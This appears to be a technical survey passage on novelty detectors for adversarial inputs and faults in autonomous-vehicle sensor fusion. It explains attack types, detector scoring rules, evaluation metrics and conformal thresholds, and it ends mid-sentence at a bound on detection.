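# Anomaly-based detection of adversarial inputs in multimodal sensor systems

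## Sensor channels, attacks on them and the idea of a novelty detector

Anomaly-based detection identifies when a machine's sensor data have gone wrong, whether through an attack or a fault. Its central tool is the novelty detector, a model that engineers train only on normal data and that flags any input unlike those data. The most common kind is the one-class classifier, so called because all its training data belong to one class. Engineers can use anomaly-based detection in robots, drones, cars and industrial plants, since each acts on readings from several sensors, any of which can fail or be attacked.

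A novelty detector is fitted only to normal data. Its main attraction is that it needs no examples of attacks, but its main weakness, for the same reason, is that it cannot be used to tell why an input is unusual.

### One vehicle and its sensors

Amazon's robotaxi, the Zoox, has 14 cameras, 8 to 12 LiDAR units, 8 to 20 radar modules, inertial sensors and a high-precision satellite-navigation receiver, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026). Each sensor's data stream is a sensor channel.

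A camera records a flat image with colour and texture. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional point cloud. Radar transmits a radio wave of changing frequency and mixes the echo with the outgoing signal to work out distance and speed. The satellite-navigation receiver gives an absolute position, and the inertial sensors track acceleration and orientation so the vehicle can keep estimating its position when the satellite signal drops out.

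No single sensor does everything well. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates the camera poor in both rain and fog, LiDAR medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both. But radar has coarse resolution, and neither radar nor LiDAR records colour. Multimodal systems therefore use fusion, which combines several channels into one estimate or decision.

Fusion can happen at three points. Write D₁ to Dₘ for the raw data of m sensors, E for the step that computes features (a list of numbers that summarises the raw data), G for the merging step, and H for the step that turns features into an output such as a list of objects. In the scheme of Wei and colleagues, only the position of G changes:

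- Early fusion, H(E(G(D₁, …, Dₘ))), merges raw data, for instance by projecting radar points onto the camera image.
- Mid-level fusion, H(G(E(D₁), …, E(Dₘ))), computes features for each sensor and merges those. It is the most widely used design.
- Late fusion, G(H(E(D₁)), …, H(E(Dₘ))), lets each channel produce its own detections and merges only these.

Papers do not always use the names of the fusion levels as the formulas define them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies one design as late fusion although it joins the features of the two sensors, which is mid-level fusion by the formulas. For security, what matters is how far each channel is processed before it is combined with the others. Gupta and Passerone argue that early and mid-level fusion let an error in one stream spread into the shared representation before that stream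 has been verified. Late fusion keeps each channel's decision separate, which makes the decisions easier to cross-check, but the system may lose some of the benefit of reasoning over all the data together.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 48 attack studies, that an attacker can target the rule that late fusion uses to reconcile the sensors. A typical rule projects a LiDAR detection onto the camera image and accepts it and a camera detection as one object if their boxes overlap enough.

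### Attacks, faults and new towns

An adversarial input is sensor data deliberately altered to make the system err. A digital attack changes the data after the sensor has recorded them, typically the pixel values of an image. The attacker needs access to the data path. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them.

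A physical attack changes the scene and leaves the electronics alone. Examples are stickers on a sign, a printed patch on a car or an oddly shaped object by the road. Such an attack can be very cheap. Gupta and Passerone recount an experiment in which the attackers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier classified it as an 80 km/h sign.

Signal spoofing sends the sensor a false version of the signal it normally receives. A laser can add false points to a LiDAR point cloud. A radio transmitter can make a radar detect a nonexistent car or miss a real one. False satellite signals can shift the vehicle's estimated position. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for the camera, medium for LiDAR, which requires a calibrated laser, and medium to high for radar, which requires a programmable radio.

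Attackers also differ in what they know about the perception model. In the usual scheme, a white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. A grey-box attacker has only some of this, for example the architecture without the weights. A black-box attacker can only observe inputs and outputs, or build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Even an attacker with full access to the camera network may not know that a detector runs beside it. An informed attacker knows about the detector and shapes the input to evade it as well. A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these attackers produced the test inputs.

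A corrupted input, by contrast, is sensor data that has degraded unintentionally. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention blurred camera images, worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. Rain and fog can also corrupt inputs. An attack and corruption can affect the same image, although the two are distinct in principle. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a test with an altered stop sign under severe sun glare, in which the perception system failed outright.

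Input can also be merely new. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads that is driven in Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts are different. This is a distribution shift, a change in the data relative to the training set. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, where new kinds of object appear, from covariate shift, where familiar objects look different. Neither is necessarily harmful. Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who equate unfamiliar with unsafe, since autonomous systems can handle unknown situations safely. But the engineers can no longer guarantee safety, because they assumed a particular operating area in their safety argument.

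A novelty detector cannot distinguish between these cases. It gives each input an anomaly score, a single number that measures how far the input is from normal data, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The score does not indicate why the input is abnormal.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) fitted a detector to Cityscapes, a collection of street images mostly from German cities, and ran it on other images, none of which involved an attack. Given a random image of an Indian road and a random ordinary Cityscapes image, the detector rated the Indian image as more anomalous 99.8% of the time. The figure was 99.9% both for a different driving data set, which the researchers chose as a minor change, and for a set of fog, rain, snow and night scenes.

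These figures compare each set with Cityscapes, not with one another, so they do not prove that the scores coincide. But even if snow scored a little higher than India, nobody could know which range of scores belonged to which cause without examples of both.

The same detector had trouble with light fog. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog at three densities, and the foggy image got a higher anomaly score than the clear one in 68% of pairs at the lightest density and 98.5% at the heaviest. The weaker detection in light fog matters less because light fog also did less damage. One perception model scored 75.8 on a standard measure of pixel labelling in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the heaviest. So for fog, the anomaly score roughly tracked the harm. An attacker, however, wants a small change in the data to cause a large change in the output.

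The features used to compute the score may still help identify the cause. To use them this way, engineers need something besides normal data from one channel, such as labelled examples of each cause or a cross-sensor check, which tests whether two or more channels agree about the same scene.

### Why train on normal data alone?

A supervised detector trained on examples of attacks can identify which attack it has found. The detector in *AD²* (2026), for example, takes the current and previous frames from a car's cameras and labels them as benign or as one of three known attacks. But such a detector needs labelled examples of every attack it is meant to identify, and it has no label for any other attack.

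Hodge and colleagues report that supervised detectors tend to do better than the alternatives when the training data are complete, accurate and fully labelled. Complete data are hard to get because real attacks on vehicles are rare and take many forms, and an attacker can invent a new one after the detector has gone into service. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the problem more generally, noting that the novelty class is often missing from training sets, badly sampled or poorly defined.

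A one-class classifier does not need a list of attack methods. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a simple version for speech systems. Training finds a small sphere in feature space that encloses the genuine recordings, and the detector treats anything outside it as adversarial. This could work across attack methods because the sphere is not fitted to any particular one.

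This makes the detector depend more heavily on the normal data. If the training set contains an attack, the detector may learn to accept it. If the set contains no snow, every snowfall is an anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues note that snow is no longer a novelty once the training set includes snowy images.

Detectors described as "normal-only" sometimes use abnormal data too. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) fit their camera monitor to normal images to catch shifts that nobody anticipated, but they choose its threshold using a few normal and abnormal samples. A stricter method would set the threshold from normal data alone, by fixing the share of normal inputs that the detector may flag.

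### Where the detector sits and what an alarm can do

A per-channel detector sits between one sensor and the point of fusion. It can be part of the perception model, which Hodge and colleagues call a filter, or a separate program, which they call a wrapper. A filter needs less computation than a wrapper, but unlike a wrapper, its performance depends on the model it is meant to check.

After an alarm, the system can drop the channel, lower its weight, switch to another sensor or stop. The first two are easiest with late fusion. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) lists voting, weighted rules and Bayesian inference among the ways to combine decisions from different sensors. Suppose the camera, LiDAR and radar give probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 that an obstacle lies ahead. With equal weights, the average is 0.6. It rises to 0.78 if the system cuts the camera's weight to a fifth,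 and to 0.85 if it drops the camera. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes late fusion as robust to missing data but lists inconsistent decisions as a drawback. A network that merges raw data can't be adjusted this way unless its designers trained it to work with a channel missing.

Switching to another sensor only helps if that sensor can do the same job. LiDAR cannot replace a camera at a traffic light because it does not detect colour. The available sensors also differ between vehicles. Gupta and Passerone describe Tesla's perception as vision-only, while Mobileye keeps its camera subsystem independent of its radar-LiDAR subsystem. A system can also change how it fuses sensor data. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes HydraFusion, which chooses early, middle or late fusion to suit the driving scene. This choice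 depends on understanding the scene accurately, which a bad sensor can prevent.

Hodge and colleagues mention two possible responses to an alarm, calling a human operator and switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. Engineers can also retrain the model later. However, the detector raises the same alarm for an adversarial patch as for an unfamiliar town, and ignoring the camera is sensible only in the first case. An attacker who can trigger alarms at will can also halt the vehicle without fooling the model.

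### Measuring a detector

For example, ten camera images might have anomaly scores from 1 to 10. Four are abnormal and six are normal, including one from a new town.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | normal | normal | normal | normal | abnormal | normal | abnormal | normal (new town) | abnormal | abnormal |

The detector flags the five images that score above the threshold of 5. Three are abnormal and two are normal. The first four measures below depend on this threshold. AUROC does not require a chosen threshold, and the definition of FPR95 determines which threshold to use.

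| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall), R | share of abnormal inputs that the detector flags | 3/4 = 75% |
| False-alarm rate | share of normal inputs that the detector flags | 2/6 = 33% |
| Precision, P | share of flagged inputs that are abnormal | 3/5 = 60% |
| F2 score | 5PR / (4P + R), a blend of precision and recall that favours recall | 0.71 |
| AUROC | chance that a random abnormal input scores as more anomalous than a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 21/24 = 0.875 |
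| FPR95 | share of abnormal inputs that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass; lower is better | 2/4 = 50% |

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. In the example, there are 24 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. The abnormal image with score 5 scores higher than four normal ones, the image with score 7 scores higher than five, and the other two score higher than all six. The abnormal image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The percentages from Schmidt and colleagues above are AUROC values. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, note that class imbalance does not affect this measure. It does affect precision, which falls as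 attacks become rarer even if the detector stays the same. Many papers use a score that is higher for normal inputs, as *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests, does, but the AUROC is the same.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". In the definition of Keser and colleagues, which applies from here on, "positive" means normal, so a false positive is an abnormal input that passes as normal. FPR95 is therefore the share of anomalies that the detector misses, not the rate of false alarms. In the example, accepting at least 95% of the six normal images means accepting all six, so the threshold rises to 8 and the abnormal images with scores 5 and 7 also pass as normal.

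Other researchers use the opposite convention, setting the threshold to catch 95% of the abnormal inputs and counting the normal ones that the detector flags. On the same ten images, this gives 33% instead of 50%. Becktor and colleagues found both conventions in papers that cite one another, and these papers often don't state which one they use.

The detection and false-alarm rates depend as much on which inputs are labelled abnormal as on the formulas. Counting the new town as abnormal raises the detection rate at the original threshold from 75% to 80% and lowers the false-alarm rate from 33% to 20%, although the detector has not changed. Schmidt and colleagues count Indian roads as abnormal, so an alarm there is a correct detection, but a company moving its cars to India would consider it a false alarm.

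The choice of abnormal data can also affect results more than the number of test images does. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), an image benchmark, puts the standard error of FPR95 at no more than 1.95 percentage points with 655 abnormal images. FPR95 varied by 12.7 to 16.4 points between different sets of abnormal images.

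## How the main detectors score an input

A novelty detector uses a rule to turn each input into an anomaly score, and most of these rules approximate the same ideal detector. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an input x at which the probability density of normal data, p(x), is at or below a threshold τ. If engineers tolerate false alarms on a share α of normal inputs, the ideal detector accepts the smallest region that holds at least 1 − α of the normal data and flags everything outside it.

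Nobody knows p(x) for a camera on a moving car, so every detector has to estimate the density, or at least the edge of the region. According to the review, choosing the smallest region also assumes that anomalies are equally likely anywhere in the data space. That is a fair guess for faults but a poor one for attacks, because attackers deliberately pick inputs close to normal ones.

Most detectors below work on a feature vector f computed from the raw data. Whatever scoring rule they use, these detectors cannot detect a change to the raw data that does not alter f.

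### Distance from the mean

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far f lies from the mean of the normal data, in units that depend on how much those data vary in that direction. Training consists of computing the mean μ and the covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each feature and the extent to which features vary together. The score is

d²(f) = (f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ).

For two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 0.04, the squared Mahalanobis distance is d² = f₁² + f₂²/0.04. The point (1.5, 0) has d² = 2.25 and the point (0, 1) has d² = 25, although (0, 1) is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance. The second feature has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a value of 1 is five standard deviations from the mean. If the features are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 99% of normal points score below 9.21. With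 that threshold, the detector flags only (0, 1).

The score depends on the correlation between features as well as their variances. If the two features are successive readings from one speed sensor, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, the pair (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.4 and the pair (1.5, −1.5) scores 45. The second pair scores higher because successive readings rarely differ that much, even though each reading is unremarkable alone.

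According to the review, using this distance is equivalent to fitting a single Gaussian to the data and scoring inputs by their likelihood. The detector catches extreme values and broken linear relations between features, but it misses anomalies inside an ellipsoid around the mean, which can fit the data poorly. For example, if half the training images were taken in daytime and half at night, the mean brightness falls in the gap between the two groups. That brightness scores zero, the most normal score possible, even though the camera never recorded an image with it.

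This problem gets worse as the number of features grows. With 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features, normal inputs have d² close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An input exactly at the mean scores 0, so the detector rates it as the most normal, although no normal input looks like it. A lower limit on the score would catch this case, but the usual rule has only an upper limit.

When the training data have class labels, a detector can measure the distance to the nearest class mean instead. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) use features from a trained image classifier to compute a mean for each class and a covariance shared by all classes. This step needs only normal data. Their full method also shifts each input slightly towards its nearest class, repeats the measurement at several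 layers of the network and weights the layers with a logistic regression. They trained the regression on normal and abnormal images or, in a second version, on normal images and adversarial images from a simple attack. Because both versions train on more than normal data, the full method is not strictly a novelty detector.

### Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows

A Gaussian mixture deals with the day-and-night problem by using several ellipsoids:

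p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Sₖ),

where N is the Gaussian density and the weights πₖ add up to 1. The standard fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. It first works out how much of each training point belongs to each component, then recomputes every component's weight, mean and covariance from its share of the points. The anomaly score is −log p(f). With two equal components of variance 1 centred at −3 and 3, the density at 0 is about a 45th of the density at either centre. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would peak at 0.

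To choose the number of components, Keser and colleagues, who fit mixtures to features of driving images, try a series of values and keep the one with the best Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A mixture detects inputs that fall between clusters. It misses inputs beside a curved region of normal data if a component extends past the region's edge, and it accepts a fault that occurred often enough during data collection to get its own component.

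A kernel density estimator avoids the choice by placing a small bump on every training point and adding up the bumps. However, the number of samples it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features.

A normalizing flow can follow curved regions. It is an invertible neural network g that maps each feature vector to another of the same length, and training adjusts g to make the training data as likely as possible, on the assumption that the mapped data follow a standard Gaussian. The density of an input is

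p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J(f)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for how much g stretches the space around f. The score is again −log p(f).

Keser and colleagues use a design called RealNVP, which keeps the determinant easy to compute. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part x₁ alone, and replaces the second with

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

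where s and t are neural networks. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the entries of s(x₁). For the two uncorrelated features above, one layer with s = ln 5 and t = 0 is enough. It multiplies the second feature by 5, both variances become 1, and (0, 1) lands on (0, 5), whose squared length is 25, the Mahalanobis value again. Curved regions need an s and t that change with x₁.

Flows can also miss anomalies. In the 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues fitted RealNVP to points from two separate crescents, and the model assigned density to a band connecting them, so inputs in that band would pass as normal. On images, flows often give anomalies a high likelihood. The review cites work that attributes this to low-level features, which dominate the likelihood in current designs. A flow fitted to raw pixels may therefore detect noise but miss an unfamiliar object with familiar textures.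 Keser and colleagues instead fit the flow to features from another network, which makes detection depend on the choice of features.

### Nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

All the methods so far except the kernel density estimator compress the normal data into a formula. A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the data and scores an input by its average distance to the k closest training points. It needs no fitting, but the vehicle has to store the training set. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) rule it out for cameras for this reason in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

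This score adapts to normal data of any shape and catches inputs that fall in gaps in that data. It misses any input close to k stored points, including a near-copy of a fault that was mistakenly included in the training set. It also judges distance by the same standard everywhere, although normal data may be dense in some places and sparse in others.

The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for density in four steps:

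1. For each training point o, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, r(o).
2. For an input x and each neighbour o, take the larger of r(o) and the distance from x to o. The floor r(o) stops very small distances from distorting the result.
3. Average these values over the k neighbours of x. One divided by the average is the local density of x.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of x.

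A score near 1 means x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high score means it is much more isolated than they are.

For example, suppose the normal data has a dense group at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a sparse group at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and k is 2. An input at 0.9 has an average neighbour distance of 0.55, and an input at 15 has 1.5, so the plain distance ranks 15 as more abnormal. The local outlier factor is 3.7 for 0.9 and 1.3 for 15, which reverses the order. That seems right, because 15 continues the spacing of its group and 0.9 does not.

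The correction can also hide a new fault if the training set contains a few similar ones, because those form a small dense group in which the new fault looks normal. Both neighbour scores become less effective when there are many features, because distances between points tend to become similar in high-dimensional spaces.

Keser and colleagues test a score that resembles these but behaves more like a distance from the mean. It is the average cosine similarity between an input's feature vector and that of every training image. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so doubling every feature of an input doesn't change its score. If all feature vectors have length 1, the average ranks inputs exactly as similarity to the mean vector does, so this score also can't detect gaps between clusters.

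### Support vector methods

A detector with a fixed threshold uses only one contour of the density, so estimating the whole density is unnecessary. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) presents the one-class support vector machine, which estimates the boundary directly.

It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A kernel of this sort acts as a dot product between positions φ(x) and φ(y) in a space with very many dimensions. In that space every input lies at distance 1 from the origin, and an input unlike the training data is almost at right angles to all of them. A flat plane can therefore cut the training data off from the origin, with strange inputs on the origin's side. Training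 solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the direction of the plane, ρ sets its offset, n is the number of training points, and ξᵢ measures how far point i falls short of the plane. The anomaly score is ρ − w·φ(x), which is positive on the origin's side. Computing the score doesn't require constructing φ, because w·φ(x) equals a weighted sum of kernel values between x and some of the training points, called support vectors.

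The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of training points left outside. If w is fixed and ρ rises by a small δ, the term −ρ lowers the objective by δ, while each training point outside the plane raises it by δ/(νn). Raising ρ therefore lowers the objective only while fewer than νn points are outside, so at most νn end up there. With 5,000 training frames and ν = 0.01, that is at most 50 frames. The bound does not cover new normal frames, which may fall outside more often because the plane was fitted to the training frames.

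No comparable rule exists for γ. If γ is too large, the accepted region breaks up into small areas around single training points. If it is too small, the region becomes one loosely fitting area. A single value also has to work for both dense and sparse areas. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) picked γ for their comparison using labels for a tenth of the test samples, which an engineer with only normal data cannot do. They acknowledged that this gave the method a small supervised advantage.

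Support vector data description, or SVDD, replaces the plane with the smallest sphere around the data:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere with centre c and radius R to the training data, and scores an input by its squared distance from c minus R². With a Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to the one-class support vector machine. The solution gives every training point a weight, and the centre is the weighted average of the points. *Multimodal subspace support vector data description* (Sohrab, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2021) explains that points inside the sphere have weight zero, points on its surface have a positive weight, and points outside have the maximum weight. The oddest training frames therefore determine the boundary, while the thousands of ordinary frames inside have no effect on it. The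 maximum weight, 1/(νn), limits the influence of any one bad frame.

Both methods detect inputs wherever kernel similarity to the training data is low, including in gaps within that data if γ suits the size of the gaps. They miss small changes that leave an input within the kernel's width of normal data.

Sohrab and colleagues extend SVDD to several sensors. Their method learns one projection matrix per sensor, maps all the sensors' features into a shared space and fits a single sphere around them. Training alternates between solving for the sphere with the projections fixed and updating the projections with the sphere's weights fixed. The method compares each sensor's point with the sphere's centre, not with the other sensors' points. A camera image from one street and a LiDAR scan from another could both lie inside the sphere, so the method does not check whether the sensors agree.

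### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Kernel methods depend on the features that engineers supply. Deep SVDD, the method of the 2018 paper, trains a neural network φ(x; W) with weights W to produce the features and the sphere together. Its simpler version solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²,

where the second term, a sum over the network's layers, keeps the weights small. The anomaly score is the squared distance ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². A second version has an explicit radius and a ν that works as in SVDD. To pull all normal inputs towards one point, the network has to keep what they have in common and discard the ways in which they differ.

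Ruff and colleagues first train an autoencoder (described below) and copy its encoder's weights into the network. They then run the training data through the network once, fix c at the average output, and continue training by gradient descent.

The objective has a useless perfect solution. If the network outputs c for every input, the loss apart from the weight penalty is zero, every input scores zero, and the detector cannot tell an attack from a clear road. The 2018 paper proves that training can reach this collapse in three ways:

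- **A movable centre.** With all weights at zero, the network's output is constant. If training can also move c, it can place c exactly there.
- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output. Even with c fixed, a layer with zero weights passes on its bias alone, and the network can adjust this constant until the final output equals c.
- **Bounded activations.** A sigmoid unit never exceeds 1. With a large enough weight on a feature that is always positive, it outputs almost exactly 1 for every input, and the next layer can use that 1 as a bias.

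Ruff and colleagues' remedies are to fix c away from the zero-weight output, remove all bias terms and use unbounded activations such as ReLU. Their original paper is a more reliable source for these rules than *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023), which repeats them but reverses the last one.

Removing bias terms limits what the network can represent. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) keeps them and also trains the network to sort the training inputs into randomly assigned classes, a task that a network with constant output would fail. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of Deep SVDD, since a powerful network may map all inputs to nearly the same point. It also criticises Deep SVDD for setting the centre and radius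 by a heuristic, which can produce a sphere far from the best one.

Deep SVDD can detect departures from complex patterns that no engineer thought to measure, but it can miss changes in features that the network discarded. For instance, if every training image has the same camera tint, training does not require the network to keep information about tint, so a change of tint may not affect the score. The objective also pulls points towards the centre without spreading them evenly, which can leave parts of the sphere empty. The 2023 paper shows a learned sphere with a large empty area, and the detector accepts any abnormal input that the network maps there.

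### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input x into a short code, and a decoder network, which tries to rebuild x from that code. Training minimises the average squared difference between normal inputs and their reconstructions x̂. An input's anomaly score is its squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². As Lo, Oza and Patel write in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), the autoencoder is expected to reconstruct normal data accurately but not anomalous data.

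The training objective does not enforce the second half. For example, the linear version, principal component analysis, keeps the few directions in which the normal data vary most and rebuilds each input from its position along them. If it can keep only one direction for the two uncorrelated features above, it keeps the first feature and replaces the second with its mean. The point (0, 1) comes back as (0, 0), an error of 1. The point (1.5, 0) comes back unchanged, and so does (100, 0), even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is 10,000. Reconstruction error detects inputs that lie off the surface on which normal data lie. The linear version cannot detect anomalies on that surface, however far they are from the normal data, and a deep autoencoder may also rebuild some anomalies well.

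The length of the code is hard to choose. Without compression, the autoencoder copies every input, including attacks. If the code carries no information, the best reconstruction is the average training input, and the score is just the input's distance from that average. Normal but rare details can also raise the score. In Cai and Koutsoukos's driving simulations, a speed-limit sign briefly made a normal scene look suspicious because their autoencoder could not reconstruct the sign accurately. Their model was a variational autoencoder, which produces a range of possible codes for each input and can therefore generate several reconstructions of one frame.

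For a time series, the input can be a window of consecutive readings. With m sensors and w time steps, the window is a vector of m × w numbers, so the autoencoder also learns to reproduce patterns in the order of the readings. The order matters because, according to the 2020 review, a series can be anomalous even when each of its values is normal. For example, the two speed readings with a correlation of 0.9 form a window of length 2. Principal component analysis with one direction keeps only their average, so it reconstructs the jump (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 4.5.

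The detector reconstructs the steady pair (1.5, 1.5) perfectly, but a sensor frozen at 1.5 produces the same pair. A frozen signal is often easier to reconstruct than a normal noisy one, so its error may be unusually low. The detector can also miss slow drift. If an attacker shifts a satellite-navigation position by less per window than the vehicle's normal movement varies, every window can look ordinary. Longer windows make slower drifts visible but delay the alarm.

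### Setting the threshold

These scores have no common scale, so a Mahalanobis distance of 25 and a reconstruction error of 25 are not comparable. The chi-squared table works only for Gaussian features. Engineers therefore usually score normal data held out of training and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores. For a false-alarm rate of about 1% with 1,000 held-out frames, they use the 990th-lowest score, which leaves ten frames above the threshold. Thresholds set on training frames tend to be too low, because the model was fitted to those frames and tends to give them lower scores than new ones.

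Conformal prediction turns this procedure into a guarantee. The held-out frames become a calibration set, and a new input x with score s(x) receives a p-value. For scores that rise with abnormality, the formula in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), becomes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1),

where n is now the number of calibration frames. The detector flags x if p(x) is at most ε. With 99 calibration frames and ε = 0.05, it flags x when no more than four of them score as high.

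The guarantee is that a normal input has at most a probability ε of setting off an alarm. *ConfHit* (2026) sets out two conditions for it. The score must not have been trained on the calibration frames, and the calibration frames and the new input must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it lands among the top five with probability 5/100. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds for any distribution of the data and for any of the detectors above.

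The guarantee also holds for a detector that assigns scores at random, which would flag 5% of normal frames and only 5% of attacks. It covers the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, because an attacker's input is not exchangeable with normal frames. It also does not hold for normal frames after a distribution shift.

The number of calibration frames limits how small ε can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration frames. Cai and Koutsoukos, like many others, leave out the 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the formula, so a frame that scores above the whole calibration set gets a p-value of zero. In one of their experiments, the set had 127 images. A normal frame has about a 1 in 128 chance of scoring above all of them, and the detector would then flag it at any ε.

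Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, a weakness that matters more to someone with a single vehicle. With ε = 0.05, the true false-alarm rate for one set typically lies between about 3% and 7% if the set has 99 frames, and between about 4.3% and 5.7% if it has 999. A team with an unlucky set would have too many false alarms for as long as it used that set. The paper gives a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but the detector then misses more adversarial inputs.

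The p-values of different frames also depend on one another because they share a calibration set. This dependence can invalidate methods that pool evidence. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at the 5% level. Bates and colleagues show that this rate rises to 20.5% when the calibration set is large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs.

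### Correlated frames

Video violates the exchangeability condition because, at 20 frames a second, consecutive frames are nearly identical. A calibration set of 2,000 consecutive frames covers 100 seconds of driving, perhaps on a single street, and its scores vary far less than those of 2,000 frames from different days. False alarms also come in bursts, since whatever made one frame unusual is still there in the next.

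Cai and Koutsoukos designed their detector for this setting. A single p-value per frame would be too jumpy (at ε = 0.01 and 20 frames a second, it would average 12 false alarms a minute), so they combine N p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ a·pᵢᵃ⁻¹ da.

Each factor is large when pᵢ is small. At a = ½, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.7. Over ten frames, the product is almost 10 million if every p-value is 0.01, and 0.03 if every p-value is 0.5. The integral averages over all values of a, so there is no need to choose one.

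The detector obtains the N p-values in two ways. With Deep SVDD, it takes them from the last N frames. The window is short because frames are correlated, and a product over the whole drive would keep growing even on normal data. Frames within the window are assumed to differ only by random noise, though the paper acknowledges that their p-values are not guaranteed to be independent or uniform. With the variational autoencoder, the detector generates N reconstructions of the current frame and computes a p-value for each. These all depend on the same frame, so one harmless oddity lowers all of them together, as happened at the speed-limit sign. A running total of M over time, which falls back when M is low, keeps such moments from raising an alarm immediately.

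Neither version keeps the conformal guarantee for a whole drive. The alarm threshold on M or on the running total comes from a search for settings with an average detection delay below 25 frames, which can only be measured on abnormal drives. The low false-alarm count in simulation, at most 2 in 108 normal drives, is therefore an experimental result for those drives that the theorem does not guarantee.

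When a detector pools over frames, evidence of a persistent change such as heavy rain builds up quickly, but an attack that lasts a single frame can go undetected. For example, at a = ½, one frame with a p-value of 0.01 and nine frames with p-values of 0.5 give a product of only 0.2.

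## What mathematical results say about detection

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks. A limit on the two together depends on how much attacked data differ from normal data. Let P be the distribution of normal sensor data and Q the distribution of the data an attacker produces. Their total variation distance, TV, is half the area between the two density curves, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, prove that every detector satisfies

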